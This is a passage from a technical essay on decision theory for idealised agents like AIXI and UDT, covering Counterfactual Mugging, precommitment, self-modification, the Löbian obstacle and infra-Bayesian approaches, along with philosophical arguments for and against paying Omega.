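The proposed solution keeps the weak agent's ignorance in a "logical prior", a set of weights on mathematical theories that may contradict themselves. One theory might add "the billionth digit of pi is even" to ordinary arithmetic, and another might add that it is odd. The agent doesn't choose an action directly. It chooses a program to run, in these steps:

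1. It picks one of the theories at random according to the weights.
2. It generates random proofs in that theory, with a probability that depends on their length, and discards the invalid ones.
3. Among the proofs that running a given program would lead to some particular payoff, it takes the share that arrive at each payoff as that payoff's probability.
4. It runs the program with the highest expected payoff.

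Under Omega's bet, the theory in which the digit is odd keeps its weight, so the agent chooses a program that pays. If someone offers an ordinary bet on the digit, the agent chooses a program that calculates the digit and bets accordingly. An earlier method of building theories one axiom at a time could not continue when both an axiom and its negation led to a quick contradiction.

AIXI is never ignorant of mathematical facts, so it has no ignorance for such a prior to preserve. The post on the four motivations also expresses doubt that an agent has a compelling reason to ignore logical facts it knows from the start. Someone who cares about other possible worlds may have a reason to pay when the coin is ordinary. But once they know that the digit is even, they know there is no possible world in which it is odd and Omega pays them.

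### Freezing or rewinding selfish values

The timing of a change also matters for agents whose values change as they learn. In the discussion of Dai's post, an egoist is about to be copied, and one copy will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other. If the egoist has an even chance of becoming either copy, it gets an average of 0.5 units if the chooser takes the 1 unit, and 1 unit if the chooser gives the other copy 2.

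For AIXI, this is the mugging in another form. The copy that chooses is like an agent that has seen tails, and the copy that receives is like one that has seen heads. AIXI's programs can't make the receiver's reward depend on what AIXI would do as the chooser. Without a way to bind itself, AIXI plans to take the 1 unit, which adds 0.5 to its average whatever the other copy does. If it can rewrite itself before the copying and believes that both copies will inherit the change, it will rewrite itself to be generous, because that is worth 1 and staying selfish is worth 0.5.

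Dai asks what a selfish agent should do if it has already begun to change. An AI whose values narrow with each observation would freeze them as they are. If it did this before the copying, the chooser would give away the 2 units, but if it did so afterwards, the chooser would keep taking the 1 unit. The AI wouldn't consider it a mistake to freeze its values later, because it judges the change by the values it has at the time.

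Dai thinks that people can do something else, because they judge their own way of deciding by what he calls "normativity" or "philosophy". A person might decide that letting observations change their values was an error, and rewind them to what they were before. Rewinding to just before the copying would make the chooser generous. Dai notes that someone who rewound to before their first observation would no longer be selfish at all. He also considers keeping the "irrational" decision theory, because people may value having one that isn't too alien, but he reaches no conclusion.

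To rewind AIXI, a designer would instead have to restore the programs its observations had ruled out, because the weights of its programs change but its goal of maximizing reward doesn't. Restoring them wouldn't make AIXI pay Omega, since refusing is still $50 better with the heads case back in the sum.

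## Choosing and trusting the new decision procedure

An agent that can rewrite itself in time still has to choose a new decision procedure. A rule that earns money from Omega may lose money to other predictors, or work badly in situations the agent never considered. If the successor reasons instead of following a fixed rule, the agent also needs grounds for expecting it to reason well.

### Predictors that reward refusal

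The commenter who invented No-mega, a being that gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega, argued that no commitment is good in itself, because a superintelligence that rewards refusers could exist just as easily as one that rewards payers. The best commitment therefore depends on which one the agent expects to meet. The commenter expected to meet neither and declined to commit either way.

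Committing to pay is better than committing to refuse only if the probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is below about 33%, or below 9/29 with the payoffs that one participant in the discussion of *Counterfactual Mugging* used. Another participant guessed that the two beings are about equally likely. At 50%, committing to refuse is worth $5,000 and committing to pay is worth $2,475, because No-mega rewards refusers every time, while Omega rewards payers only on heads.

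Nesov replied that the agent commits only to paying in the exact situation he described, not to handing $100 to anyone who asks. This protects the agent from ordinary swindlers but not from No-mega, who bases the reward on what the agent would do in that same situation.

Someone else replied that once Omega has appeared, the chance that Omega exists is about 1 and No-mega remains very improbable. A critic asked why an agent should update on Omega's arrival, as this reply requires, but not on the coin. If the agent updates on neither, the value of paying depends on p, and if it updates on both, it should refuse. Paying has the full expected value of $4,950 only if the agent takes Omega's arrival as given and still counts heads as possible.

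*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) discusses a variant of the bet in which Omega's coin is biased and the agent sees some practice tosses before the real one. Omega asks for $10 on one side and offers $100 on the other. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of the losing side is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over everything the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the practice tosses and pay. So an agent that chooses its policy from the prior can update on a fact when its response to that fact doesn't affect what it gets in the other cases.

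No-mega fails this test because the agent's answer to Omega determines what it receives if No-mega appears, so the agent can't ignore No-mega just because Omega came instead. The participant who calculated the 9/29 threshold first assumed that an answer to Omega matters only in worlds where Omega exists, but dropped this assumption before doing the calculation.

A better reply is that another being could give $10,000 to people who would have paid. If this being is as likely as No-mega, the two cancel out and only Omega affects the decision. Nobody in the discussion justified assuming that they are equally likely, but AIXI's weighting gives the assumption some support, since a program that rewards a commitment to pay needs only a small change to reward a commitment to refuse.

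Without that third being, AIXI might well commit to refusing. If it is weighing just one Omega program against one No-mega program, paying is better only if the No-mega program is at least two bits longer. If it is one bit longer, p is 1/3, and refusing is worth $3,333 against $3,300 for paying. The No-mega program may not be longer at all, because it doesn't have to describe a coin toss.

More generally, a predictor can make almost any change profitable. Suppose one gives $1 million to every agent that believes 7 is an even number. An agent could profit by adopting this belief, even though it is false. So profiting from rewriting oneself doesn't show that the old way of thinking was mistaken. Anyone who draws that conclusion from Omega's bet has to explain why Omega is a better test. One answer is that Omega rewards what an agent would do, regardless of how it decides. This rules out the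 predictor that rewards false beliefs, but not No-mega, who also looks only at what the agent would do.

### Situations the agent did not foresee

Choosing a policy in advance is easy when there are few cases. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a card game they consider equivalent to Counterfactual Mugging. Alice draws a high or a low card and can show it to Bob, who then states his probability x that the card is high. Alice loses x² dollars, and Bob does best by stating what he believes.

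If Alice draws a low card, showing it costs her nothing and hiding it costs 25 cents. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card. Showing low cards therefore costs her an average of 50 cents, while never showing a card costs 25 cents. She should commit to never showing her card, although she will regret it whenever she draws a low one.

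Alice can foresee every situation she might face, because she knows there are only two cards. Demski and Garrabrant object that choosing a policy beforehand makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation. A real agent is smaller than the world it lives in and has to think of new possibilities as it goes along, so its earlier self may not know enough to decide for it. Even an agent that could foresee every situation would still have to compare the policies. With two actions and 100 possible observations, there are more than 10³⁰ policies, while an agent that waits until it has made its observation compares only two actions.

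The difficulty is different for AIXI, which has no hypotheses in which a prize depends on its policy and no program that describes its ideal successor. Its prior contains every computable environment, so no computable situation is new to it, and it has unlimited time for comparisons. Demski and Garrabrant's objection applies more directly to AIXItl, which might commit itself before meeting a predictor whose behavior none of its limited programs can reproduce.

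### Successors that act on proofs

A fixed rule such as "pay Omega on tails" needs little trust, since the agent can see what the rule will do. A successor that makes its own decisions needs more. Researchers call an agent's properties "tiling" if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them over time, so that they repeat from one version to the next like tiles on a floor. Demski and colleagues define trust similarly. An agent trusts its later self if, given the chance, it wouldn't prefer to make any of a particular set of modifications to that self.

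Causal decision theory doesn't tile, because a causal agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem would rather decide some other way. AIXI's refusal to pay Omega doesn't tile either if AIXI believes that it can rewrite itself and that Omega will respond to the rewrite.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, studied an agent that has a default action for every observation and a component, not fully trusted, that suggests alternatives. The agent accepts a suggestion only if the component supplies a valid proof, in a formal theory T, that the suggested action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's.

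Now suppose the component suggests installing a successor that works in the same way. The agent has already proved that the successor's default actions are good enough, and tries to finish the argument:

1. The successor will either take its default action or act on a proof that another action is at least as good.
2. If it takes its default action, the result is good enough.
3. If it acts on a proof, what it proved is true, so the result is again good enough.

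The third step requires T to prove that whatever the successor can prove is true. Löb's theorem makes this impossible if T is consistent and the successor also uses T. By the theorem, if T proves "if P is provable in T, then P is true", then T proves P. The agent needs T to prove this conditional for every statement the successor might prove, and a theory that did so for all statements would also prove 0 = 1. The agent therefore can't approve a successor that reasons just as it does, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

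An agent that assumes its successor is trustworthy can make terrible decisions. Fallenstein and Soares imagine one that wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. If it does nothing now, it will be in the same position at the next step. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed eventually, so waiting is safe. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

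One partial solution is for the agent to begin with a strong theory and give each successor a slightly weaker one, but if it starts seven levels up, it can justify only seven rewrites. Another is a sequence of theories that allows unlimited rewrites, but only for a limited class of statements, such as "the AI does not destroy the world before time n" for every n.

A single bet needn't raise the problem. If Omega will respond to a rewrite, a proof-based agent may be able to prove that installing the rule "pay on tails" is worth $4,950 without trusting any reasoning by the rule. The problem returns if the successor must pay Omega and then keep making its other decisions by proof.

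None of this applies to AIXI, which doesn't need proofs about its later selves. According to Fallenstein and Soares, AIXI takes as given that its future versions will maximize expected utility. It avoids the Löbian obstacle only because it assumes this instead of trying to prove it. AIXItl does search for proofs, but in Hutter's definition they concern whether a candidate program overstates the reward it will earn, not whether a rewritten AIXItl would decide well.

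### Agents that choose policies

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues build on this with several theorems about agents that maximize expected utility from the prior, without updating. They call their results "mathematical sketches".

The first theorem concerns UDT 1.1, a version of updateless decision theory that chooses a whole policy at once. The theorem assumes that a policy's utility depends only on its outward behavior, after any self-modifications have taken effect. For every policy that involves a self-modification, there is another that behaves the same way without one. The two have equal utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. In Omega's bet, a policy of paying on tails is worth $4,950 whether or not the agent first installs a rule that pays.

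Omega's bet meets the assumption about outward behavior, because Omega's payout depends only on what the agent would do on tails. The trader in Botworld violates the assumption because it inspects a robot's registers. AIXI prefers to rewrite itself in Omega's bet because it would otherwise refuse to pay. The theorem doesn't cover AIXI or AIXItl, since both update on what they observe.

Demski and colleagues don't find this theorem very satisfying. The agent makes one enormous choice at the start, so no version of it ever has to trust another. They want an agent that can trust its later self without predicting exactly what that self will do. UDT 1.0 is closer to this, because it chooses its response to each observation separately.

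An agent that makes each choice separately can also miss the best combination of choices. Suppose an agent must choose between a red and a green button twice, and forgets the first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it knows which of the two choices it is facing and thinks the other will be red with probability r, red is worth $5 × r and green $10 × (1 − r). It therefore chooses red if r is above 2/3, although choosing green twice would be better. Such an agent could gain by turning itself into UDT 1.1.

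The second theorem excludes these traps by assumption, and the agent then has no strict preference for modifying itself. Demski and colleagues object to their own proof that the agent's trust comes straight from the assumption that it makes good decisions. Their third theorem reaches the same conclusion from more detailed assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the new response isn't itself a self-modification.
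- Forcing a response through a self-modification is worth exactly as much as having that response anyway.
- The agent values its best future choice at least as highly as it would if it had worked out what that choice was.
- The response the agent would choose by itself is also the best one to combine with its other action.
- The agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0, though not which actions this will produce.

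The third assumption is very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes it by letting the agent's estimate be too low by some amount ε. The agent may then prefer a self-modification, but by at most ε. This preference disappears only if the error shrinks to zero for all the available modifications together as the agent learns.

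### How small mistakes can grow

The theorems so far concern agents that always choose what looks best to them. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied agents that fall slightly short of this in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*. They use the self-modification model of Everitt and colleagues, again with a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and a discount factor γ.

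An ε-optimizer is an agent whose choices are worth at most ε less than the best available. If it can modify itself, its expected loss at step t, compared with going back to its original policy, can be as large as

min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ)).

The second term is the most utility an agent can lose. The first term grows because of discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ at step 1, so an agent that tolerates an error of ε may install a successor that will do much more damage later. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45. By step 67 it reaches the maximum of 10, so the successor may be useless.

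These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will deteriorate. The loss matters to a designer who added discounting only to make the calculations manageable and wants the agent to keep working well, but not to someone who really does care so little about later steps.

Agents that optimize perfectly but have slightly wrong goals or beliefs don't deteriorate in this way. They keep choosing what is best according to their nearly correct goals and beliefs, and have no reason to install a successor that would do worse by that standard. If the utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step and γ is again 0.9, the agent loses at most 0.2, however much time passes. If its probabilities for the next percept are wrong by at most 0.01, it loses at most about 1.65.

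AIXI optimizes perfectly by its own beliefs, but the bound also requires those beliefs to be nearly right after every possible history, and AIXI may never learn what would follow from actions it doesn't take. The theorem also assumes that an agent foresees how a rewrite will change its later actions, and AIXI's formula doesn't include this foresight. AIXItl could behave more like an ε-optimizer, since its limits on program length and running time can make it miss the best action. But Tětek and colleagues don't calculate an ε for AIXItl, and their result would become relevant only if a builder let it rewrite itself and it could foresee the consequences.

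They also assume, as Everitt and colleagues do, that a self-modification has no direct effect on percepts. An Omega that reads the agent's new policy breaks this assumption, and can lead even a perfect optimizer to install a flawed successor. If the only available successor pays Omega but has a fault that will cost money later, the agent accepts it as long as the fault's discounted cost is below $4,950. With γ = 0.9, the agent would accept a fault that costs up to about $960,000 if it appears 50 steps later. AIXI's finite-lifetime formula doesn't discount, so AIXI would accept a fault it foresaw only if the expected cost were no more than $4,950, however late the fault appeared.

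## Choosing policies instead of rewriting, and the case for refusing

An agent that rewrites itself to pay Omega needs some reason to trust its successor, and a fault in the successor can affect every later decision. An agent whose original program already paid would avoid both problems, and some decision theorists have tried to design one. Others deny that a rational agent should pay at all. If they are right, AIXI's refusal is not a flaw it needs to fix.

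### Choosing from the prior

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which grew out of Wei Dai's work, treats an agent as a function from observations to actions and looks for the best function. In Omega's bet it works like this:

1. The agent lists its policies. It has one decision to make, so there are two: pay on tails, or refuse on tails.
2. It scores both from its prior, with heads and tails at 0.5 each. Paying scores $4,950 and refusing scores $0.
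3. When it sees tails, it looks up what the winning policy prescribes for tails, and hands over $100.

The agent knows that it has lost the coin toss and that paying the $100 will bring it nothing. It uses the observation to find the line of the policy that applies, but not to recalculate the scores, and its program stays the same.

This can become expensive. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes an Omega that tosses a single coin and then repeats its request for $100 forever. A UDT agent keeps paying, because the choice between "always pay" and "always refuse" has the same structure as the choice in the single-request problem. If Omega would have given $10,000 per request on heads, 1,000 requests cost the agent $100,000 on tails, but the policy's expected gain is still $4.95 million.

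### Two changes, not one

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) identifies which parts of an ordinary causal calculation must change for an agent to behave this way. A causal graph has a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. A mechanised graph adds a second node for each variable, which determines how that variable responds to its causes. For the agent's decision, this second node is the decision rule, which is the same as the agent's policy when it has only one decision to make.

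In these graphs, an arrow runs from the agent's decision rule to the way the predictor works, and from there to the prediction, but no arrow runs from the decision to the prediction. An agent that chooses an act sets the decision node and cuts it off from the rule, so the prediction stays the same, while an agent that chooses a rule changes both the decision and the prediction.

Their main illustration is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. A predictor that is right 99% of the time puts $1 million in the second box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. Causal and evidential agents who see the million take both boxes, so the predictor rarely gives them a full box, and they average $11,000. An agent that had bound itself to take only the second box when it sees the million would average $990,010. MacDermott and colleagues conclude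 that an agent must both choose a decision rule and stop conditioning on its observations to act as it would have precommitted to act.

They don't discuss Counterfactual Mugging, but the same analysis applies to it. The table shows how much better paying is than refusing under each combination.

| | Takes tails as given | Keeps both sides of the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses an act | −$100 | −$50 |
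| Chooses a decision rule | −$100 | $4,950 |

An agent that counts the heads outcome in its expected utility but chooses only an act treats the prize as fixed. If the agent instead chooses a rule but conditions on tails, its choice changes Omega's prediction, but that prediction doesn't affect what it receives on tails. For this reason MacDermott and colleagues prefer the word "updateless" to "policy selection". They say it is hard even to construct a reasonable problem where choosing a rule instead of an act matters to an agent that still conditions on its observations.

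People also disagree about what changing a rule means. On a physical reading, changing an agent's rule leaves its copies unchanged, while on a logical reading it changes what the program does wherever it runs. An updateless causal agent with a physical graph still defects against an identical twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and for the same reason it would refuse to pay an Omega that made its prediction by running an older copy of the agent. Functional decision theory, which combines updatelessness with the logical reading, would pay. But MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent would learn a logical graph from evidence. They think an updateless form of evidential decision theory is probably an adequate substitute, because it needs only the statistical association between decision rules and results.

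### What an updateless AIXI would need

Neither change makes AIXI pay as long as it keeps its ordinary environments. It already makes half of the first one, since *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* describes AIXI as choosing actions by comparing the expected utility of policies. Suppose a designer also removes the updating, so that AIXI scores every policy from its prior. Write T for the part of a policy that applies after tails and H for the part that applies after heads. Then

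value of the policy = P(tails) × V(tails, T) + P(heads) × V(heads, H),

where V is the expected reward on that side of the coin. AIXI's environments can't respond to a policy, so T appears only in the first term and H only in the second. The best policy therefore joins the best T to the best H, and the best T is whatever the ordinary AIXI would do after seeing tails.

To express Omega's bet, the second term has to be V(heads, H, T), so the environments must take the agent's policy as an input. For an agent with a finite lifetime, one could define an updateless AIXI by

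chosen policy = arg max(π) Σ(p) 2^(−ℓ(p)) × R(p, π).

Here π is a policy, p is a program of length ℓ(p) that can check at any point what π would do after any history, and R(p, π) is the total reward p gives to an agent that follows π. Omega is easy to write as such a program. On heads, it checks what π would do after tails and gives $10,000 if π would pay.

Suppose the coin lands tails in one program and heads in another that is n bits longer. Paying beats refusing when $10,000 × 2^(−n) is more than $100, which allows up to six extra bits. A program for heads hardly needs to be longer than one for tails, so this agent pays unless other programs, such as those with a No-mega, outweigh the pair. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* observes that people generally assume a UDT agent's prior equals the probabilities stated in the problem, but an updateless AIXI gets its prior from program lengths.

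### The call for a "UDT-AIXI"

The LessWrong commenter who said that AIXI refuses "since it updates" added that someone should write up a UDT-AIXI without such flaws, and expected this to be straightforward. Another participant had tried a few days earlier but gave up because they lacked the mathematics. The most obvious difficulty they saw was that a UDT-AIXI would probably be uncomputable, like AIXI, so it was unclear how it could find itself inside a computable universe.

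The first commenter replied that this takes AIXI too literally. AIXI defines the action an agent should take, and a definition can guide real agents even if nothing could carry it out exactly. This reply is fair up to a point, and the formula above relies on it by letting programs query the policy from outside. But a realistic Omega would predict the agent by running or analysing some machine inside the world. A program that contains such a machine produces the same output whatever policy we feed into the formula, so the formula can't represent how the agent's policy affects Omega's prediction.

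The other participant made a similar point, that once someone has fixed the programs and the utility function, nothing seems to remain for the agent to optimise. We also can't simply ask what would follow if the agent acted differently. If it chooses A, then "it chooses B" is false, and in ordinary logic a false statement implies anything, including that B would have earned a billion dollars. The first commenter suggested counting only the worlds whose history depends on the agent's strategy, and reading the agent's reward from them.

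One problem remained, and the commenter saw no easy way around it. A single world may contain several instances of the agent with different rewards. For example, if one world contains both outcomes of Omega's toss and the agent's policy is to pay, one instance loses $100 and the other gains $10,000. Adding or averaging the rewards favours this policy, while counting only the worst-off instance favours refusing. AIXI's definition doesn't specify how to combine the rewards because it assumes a single stream of them.

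A later attempt on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety, gave the environments access to the policy and found another problem. It treated the choice of a policy as a game with one player for every possible history of observations, all sharing the same payoff. The best policy is an equilibrium, meaning no player can raise the payoff by changing only its own choice, but bad policies can be equilibria too. Omega's bet avoids this problem because only the player who sees tails has a real choice.

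Randomness caused a subtler failure. Suppose an environment queries the policy twice about the same situation and gives a reward of 1 if the answers match. Either action earns 1 if the policy always chooses it, but a policy that flips a fresh coin for each answer earns only 0.5 on average. The remedy is to draw one deterministic policy first and have the environment query only that policy. Reflective oracles make this difficult because they answer randomly in borderline cases, so a program that repeats a query can get different answers. Storing the answers doesn't solve the problem for a program that makes infinitely many queries and never halts.

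The author then looked for an oracle that would draw a whole consistent set of answers at once. The standard theorem for proving that such an oracle exists did not apply. The same gap undermined an earlier post, leaving its result established only for finitely many players with finitely many moves. These obstacles concern a general theory that would also treat every other environment properly. They don't affect Omega's single question, where an agent that pays with probability x gets the prize with probability x. Its policy is worth $4,950 × x, so it should pay.

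*Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* scores a program by how good a decision it would be for a programmer to install it in a robot. Other things being equal, the best program by this measure deals well with Counterfactual Mugging, except when the agent would never have existed had the coin landed the other way. This exception arises because the measure starts from a rough model of the world that already includes the agent. The measure gives designers a goal but doesn't supply an agent that pays, because it provides no simple description of the best program.

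### Kosoy's worst-case agents

On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Vanessa Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes", including Newcomb's problem and Counterfactual Mugging. An infra-Bayesian agent uses sets of environments where AIXI uses single ones, and picks the policy with the best worst case over the set. Kosoy also thinks the approach can help when an agent is too large for its own hypothesis space, since no single hypothesis has to describe the world exactly.

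The way it handles predictors is known as the Nirvana trick. For each prediction Omega might have made, the set contains an environment with that prediction built in. If the agent ever contradicts the prediction, that environment gives it an infinite reward. An agent that looks only at the worst case ignores any environment in which it would get this reward, and so it is left with the environments where Omega was right. Applied to Omega's bet, the trick gives these expected values:

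| Policy | Omega predicted "pay" | Omega predicted "refuse" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | $4,950 | Infinite | $4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | Infinite | $0 | $0 |

Both environments are chronological, like AIXI's. The agent pays because of how it combines them. After seeing tails, it must also remember what each environment would have given it on heads, and infra-Bayesian updating keeps that record. Without the record, the worst case would be −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing, so the agent would refuse. These are the two changes that MacDermott and colleagues found necessary, in a different form.

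The trick works only if the agent has some chance of reaching a situation where it could prove the prediction wrong. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, an environment that has predicted two-boxing never shows the agent a full box. An agent that would take only the full box therefore can't contradict the prediction, and its worst case is the $1,000 in the other box. An agent that would take both boxes has the same worst case, so the method is indifferent between them. In a later note, Kosoy found the same indifference in a rule she calls DDT, and said that DDT does strictly worse in a variant of the problem. Counterfactual Mugging meets the condition because the coin lands tails half the time, so the statement on the podcast is right about that problem but too broad as a claim about the others.

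Kosoy has also asked when an agent following a given decision theory gains nothing by precommitting. She takes a problem and adds an optional early move that lets the agent fix its later choices. A theory is precommitment-stable if some policy that doesn't use the move is still optimal by that theory. Her original result on causal decision theory (CDT) covered problems where the outcome depends only on what lies downstream of the agent's decisions. She later marked this treatment of CDT as problematic and wrote a replacement, so the original result shouldn't be used as evidence.

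The much more modest replacement is that CDT is precommitment-stable if the early move affects only the choices it fixes. Nesov's contract doesn't meet this condition if Omega reads it and responds, because the signature then affects the prize directly. In that case, the result doesn't show that a causal agent is precommitment-stable.

### Wyeth's alternative

Cole Wyeth has worked on giving AIXI knowledge of itself, without making it updateless. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes an agent called self-reflective AIXI, which uses a reflective oracle to predict its own actions along with its percepts, and plans one step at a time. Wyeth argued that such an agent would act almost optimally if it was nearly certain it would keep following its own rule. He has since marked this theorem as broken, because the agent may undervalue actions it doesn't take, and he doubts that the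 theorem is true as stated.

One of his examples shows how self-doubt can harm an agent. An excellent swimmer wants to reach another island but thinks it might choose to sink once it is in the water, so it stays on shore and never learns that it would have swum. Self-reflective AIXI's knowledge of itself doesn't help it in Omega's bet, because it conditions on its history and so still refuses to pay after tails.

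In another post, *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Wyeth explains why he wouldn't build the updateless version. An agent that keeps acting on its prior magnifies any errors in that prior. In Omega's bet, a prior credence of 1% in heads is enough to make an agent pay. If the coin could only have landed tails, that 1% was a mistake, but the agent doesn't correct it after seeing tails, so an Omega that keeps asking can collect $100 each time. Wyeth adds that UDT extends the idea to mathematics, so an agent could follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about a calculation.

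Wyeth also asks how early the viewpoint should be. On the strictest version, an agent should honour commitments it would have made before it existed, in case somebody studied its design when deciding whether to build it. At that point it would have known nothing about the universe. If the viewpoint comes later, when the agent knows the basic facts, why not commit then? He answers that a limited agent can't think through every useful commitment at once, so it may need to honour some in retrospect.

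Wyeth himself prefers Son of EDT, the policy that an evidential agent would adopt given everything it currently knows. But this brings self-modification back. He admits that such an agent might begin rewriting itself at birth, when it has no more information than the updateless agent's prior contains, and that it is unsafe to "hand a newborn agent a screwdriver" unless someone can undo the damage.

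### The case for refusing

Anthony DiGiovanni rejects the assumption behind most of these designs, that rationality requires consistency over time. An agent decides at a particular moment, with the beliefs and values it has then. If it would earlier have liked to be bound to pay but now refuses, it has learned something in between. Anyone who calls the refusal a mistake has to explain why the agent should follow the judgment it made when it knew less.

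This answers the argument from profit fairly well. Nobody disputes that payers earn more on average. On DiGiovanni's view, though, an average over both sides of the coin gives someone who already knows which side came up no reason to pay. The view also allows an agent to bind itself before it learns the result, when the average does describe its prospects.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats paying as loyalty to a past self, not as a principle of choice, and gives an example of the harm such loyalty can do. Omega offers you two transparent boxes, and you see a live bomb in Left. Taking Left would burn you slowly to death, while taking Right would cover your living room in glitter. Omega put the bomb there only if it predicted that you would choose Right on seeing a bomb in Left. It errs once in a trillion trillion cases.

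A policy of taking Left is excellent when judged from the prior, because Omega almost always leaves Left empty for people who follow it. If cleaning up the glitter is as bad as losing $100, the policy is worth having unless burning to death is as bad as losing 10²⁶ dollars. The policy is nonetheless horrifying to someone looking at the bomb. Omega's bet has the same structure, but the agent loses only $100, so paying is easier to approve of.

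Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, argues on the other side that an agent shouldn't foreseeably disagree with its later self while its preferences stay fixed. The agent can still change its mind as it learns more. I may not know today whether I will want an umbrella tomorrow, but I endorse whatever my later self will decide after looking at the sky. With Omega, an agent that sees how its disposition affects the prize wants its later self to pay on tails, but foresees that its later self won't want to. It would spend up to $4,950 on a contract to overrule that self, money that an agent without the disagreement would save.

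Demski's argument is strong against such an agent, but it mostly doesn't apply to AIXI. AIXI already plans before the toss to refuse on tails, and it would sign a contract only to collect the prize. So it meets Demski's standard and still loses the $4,950. For the same reason, it doesn't need DiGiovanni's defence. The complaint against AIXI has to be that its hypotheses leave out how Omega works, which is a problem with its picture of the world and not with its consistency.

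### An agent that had no chance to commit

Nesov's agent first hears of the bet after the coin has landed tails. DiGiovanni's argument still applies, if anything more easily, because the agent has no earlier judgement about this bet for the refusal to overturn.

The appeal to loyalty is weaker here, because the agent made no promise about Omega, and perhaps no promise of any kind. If it once resolved to honour every commitment it would have wanted to make, it can pay out of loyalty to that resolution. But an agent whose first percept is Omega announcing tails has no past self to be loyal to, so on this view it may keep the money.

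Demski's principle has a similar difficulty. No earlier self considered the bet, so nobody foresaw the disagreement. A defender can extend the principle to say that an agent shouldn't disagree with its own prior, even if it never consulted that prior. But the extended principle is very close to UDT itself, so it can't serve as an independent argument for UDT.

MacDermott and colleagues offer a reason that doesn't depend on an earlier self. An agent that acts as it would ideally have precommitted to act gets the same results as one that did precommit, even if it never had the chance to. This is persuasive to the agent in their transparent-box problem, because an agent that leaves the $1,000 behind sees $1 million and takes it home. In Omega's bet, the coin has already landed when the agent is asked to pay. Paying leaves it $100 poorer, and being the kind of agent that pays benefits only those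 for whom the coin landed the other way.

That leaves Nesov's original argument from averages, which applies to the agent with no past if that agent has reason to judge its actions from the standpoint of the prior. The designer of an updateless AIXI settles this by writing the prior into the agent's definition. A person who meets Omega for the first time has no such definition, and would have to decide which of their beliefs to set aside before working out whether to pay.
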